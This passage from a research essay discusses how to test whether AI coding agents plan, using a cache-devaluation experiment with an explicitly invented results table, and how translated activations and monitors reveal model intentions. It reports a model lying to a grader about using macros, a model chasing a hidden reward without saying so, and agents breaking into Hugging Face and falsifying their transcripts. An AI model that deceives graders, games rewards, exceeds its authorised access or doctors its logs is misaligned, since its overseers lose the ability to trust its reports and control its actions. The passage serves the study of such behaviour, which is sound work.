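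The opposite worry is that models imitate the language of planning. Their training text includes many to-do lists, project schedules and accounts of how people solved problems. A model can write "First I will find the cause, then I will fix it and run the tests" because such sentences commonly come before a repair. It might write the same sentences even when its next action depends only on the latest error message. Animals can't mislead us in this way because they don't learn from written descriptions of planning.

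Both worries apply. The risk of imitation is a reason to give little weight to the text of a plan until we know that the agent's actions depend on it. The actions can still be evidence, since copying the phrase "the cache is no longer needed" doesn't explain why an agent stops working on the cache at the right moment. The risk of bias is mainly a reason to check what else could have caused a failure. A tester can address both risks by varying the usefulness of an action separately from the presence of the written plan.

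### A subgoal that loses its value halfway

Suppose a coding agent has to make a sales report run in under 10 seconds. The report currently takes 40 seconds, with 25 spent fetching exchange rates from an online service and 15 spent sorting records. The agent plans in writing to build a cache that stores each rate after fetching it once, and then to speed up the sorting. It starts writing the cache in a separate file that nothing else uses yet, so it can abandon the file without breaking the program.

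Halfway through the task, the agent opens a settings file it needs. The tester has prepared two versions. In one, the exchange rates now arrive with the nightly data, so the report no longer contacts the online service and the cache would save nothing. In the other, the names of the currencies now arrive with the nightly data, and the cache would be as useful as before. Neither version mentions the cache or tells the agent to stop anything. The two files look almost the same, so a rule such as "reconsider after any change" would have the same effect in both.

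The tester then records whether the agent's next edit continues the cache or starts on the sorting. The agent can't run the report before that edit, because it might learn from the timings that the cache made no difference. Devaluation experiments withhold the food during the test for the same reason.

In half the runs, the tester deletes the written plan and the earlier reasoning, but leaves the task, the code and the timings. The timings must stay because the agent needs those facts to choose, and deleting them would remove more than the plan. The agent must also make its next edit without writing anything first, or it could write a new plan.

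The table gives invented results for five kinds of agent, as the percentage of runs in which the next edit continues the cache:

| What guides the agent | Plan kept, cache useful | Plan kept, cache useless | Plan deleted, cache useful | Plan deleted, cache useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit, with or without the written plan | 90 | 12 | 84 | 14 |
| Expected benefit, but only through the written plan | 90 | 15 | 50 | 48 |
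| The written plan, followed as a script | 90 | 87 | 50 | 49 |
| The unfinished file | 90 | 88 | 89 | 87 |
| Expected benefit, unless a written plan overrides it | 90 | 82 | 84 | 18 |

All five agents continue a useful cache 90% of the time when their plan is intact, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them do ordinary work.

An agent that drops the useless cache even without its written plan must be getting the answer from the task and the files. It may have kept a plan in its activations, or it may have worked out the edit afresh. Either would be look-ahead if the agent based its choice on how the cache would affect the running time. But many programmers have written that caching data already stored locally is pointless, and a model could have learned this as a rule. The tester can make that rule harder to apply by spreading the information over several files, so that the agent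 has to follow two or three links to learn where the rates come from. The test also needs many subgoals other than caches.

If the agent responds to the change only when the written plan is present, its planning depends on the text, and someone monitoring the text could learn a good deal about what the agent will do. If the agent carries on with the useless cache only when the plan is present, and starts on the sorting at random when the plan is absent, it is following the text as a script. The text is still a plan in the sense used here, because it represents future actions and guides the present one, but the agent doesn't check whether the plan still makes sense.

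An agent that continues in all four conditions probably just finishes whatever is half done. The last row of the table is the strangest because deleting the plan improves the agent's choice. A tester who never deleted the plan would wrongly conclude that this agent can't respond to a change in value, when the written plan was keeping it from doing so.

Before calling a failure a habit, the tester should ask separate copies of the agent whether the report still contacts the online service. If the copies get this wrong, the agent may have kept working on the cache because it misunderstood the settings. It might need to be told about the change more clearly, as the rats had to taste the sugar again. The tester should also repeat the experiment and let the agent write before it edits. If it then drops the useless cache, the ban on writing was limiting it.

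With 100 different tasks and one run per condition, the difference between 84% and 14% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the experiment would clearly detect a real difference of that size. The difference between 50% and 48% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the experiment could miss an agent that responds only slightly to the change.

None of these results would show that the agent compared the cache with the sorting. The tester could check for this by keeping the cache useful and changing only how much time faster sorting would save. An agent that judges the cache without considering the sorting would carry on as before, while one that compares the two should switch more often as the benefit of sorting grows. The tester could also measure preparatory steps, such as installing a library that only the cache would need. If the news stops the agent from installing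 the library, the expected value of the cache was influencing the steps that lead to it.

### Reading the activations of the strongest agents

Anyone can run the cache experiment through a commercial service that lets them edit the agent's text. Looking inside the agent requires its weights, which the developers of the strongest models generally don't release. Most of the public evidence about those models therefore comes from the companies that make them.

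Anthropic's method of translating activations into text is the most relevant to planning because the user doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. It detected the planned "rabbit" in Claude Opus 4.6. Activations rebuilt from its descriptions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. Training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activations, whether or not they are true.

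Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method on a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to do a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its program saying it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the descriptions of its activations did, and they presented the false line as a way to mislead that grader. If the descriptions are right, the model represented an outcome and acted to bring it about. But a description alone can't show that the thought caused the action.

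An experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 that resembles devaluation provides better evidence. The user asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the prompt gave a reward for even ones. Opus almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of the activations at the end of that line and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. Opus gave odd numbers more often, and steering in a random direction had a smaller effect.

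The edit changed how the model represented the payoff without directly specifying a different number. Its effect is therefore harder to explain away than that of the edit that replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", which might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. This is good evidence that Opus chose its answer partly based on the payoff it represented. The choice took only one step, though, and the researchers describe the model's behaviour on this prompt as brittle. Nobody has reported a similar edit that makes an agent abandon a subgoal in the middle of a long task.

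The timing of a description can also help distinguish a plan from a later reaction. In another test, a rigged tool gave Opus the answer 492 to a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only when Opus wrote the number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy then and had not planned to deceive. A second method supported part of this account by showing that Opus had worked out its own answer before using the tool.

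When the researchers checked the descriptions' claims about the input text, many specific details were false. Broad themes were right more often, and claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true. This is a serious limitation for finding plans, because a specific sequence such as "the model will edit the settings and then delete the log" is more likely to be invented than a theme such as "the model is thinking about the tests". The describing model also learned from human text, so it could produce a plausible plan where there was none. Before relying on such a plan, a researcher should change it and see whether the agent's later actions change to match.

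*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team needs tools that translate activations into text sooner. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text may reveal less of what it computes. The update reports that translation is proving tractable and that Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on it, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Translated activations are therefore a good source of hypotheses about planning but poor final proof of it.

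Investigators may also have no activations to translate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had looked into ways of falsifying their transcripts, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those they evaluated. Henry also notes that the investigators could not run the main model again, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Without the model, nobody could restart an agent from the middle of the attack, remove its written plan or change what it stood to gain, and see what it did next.
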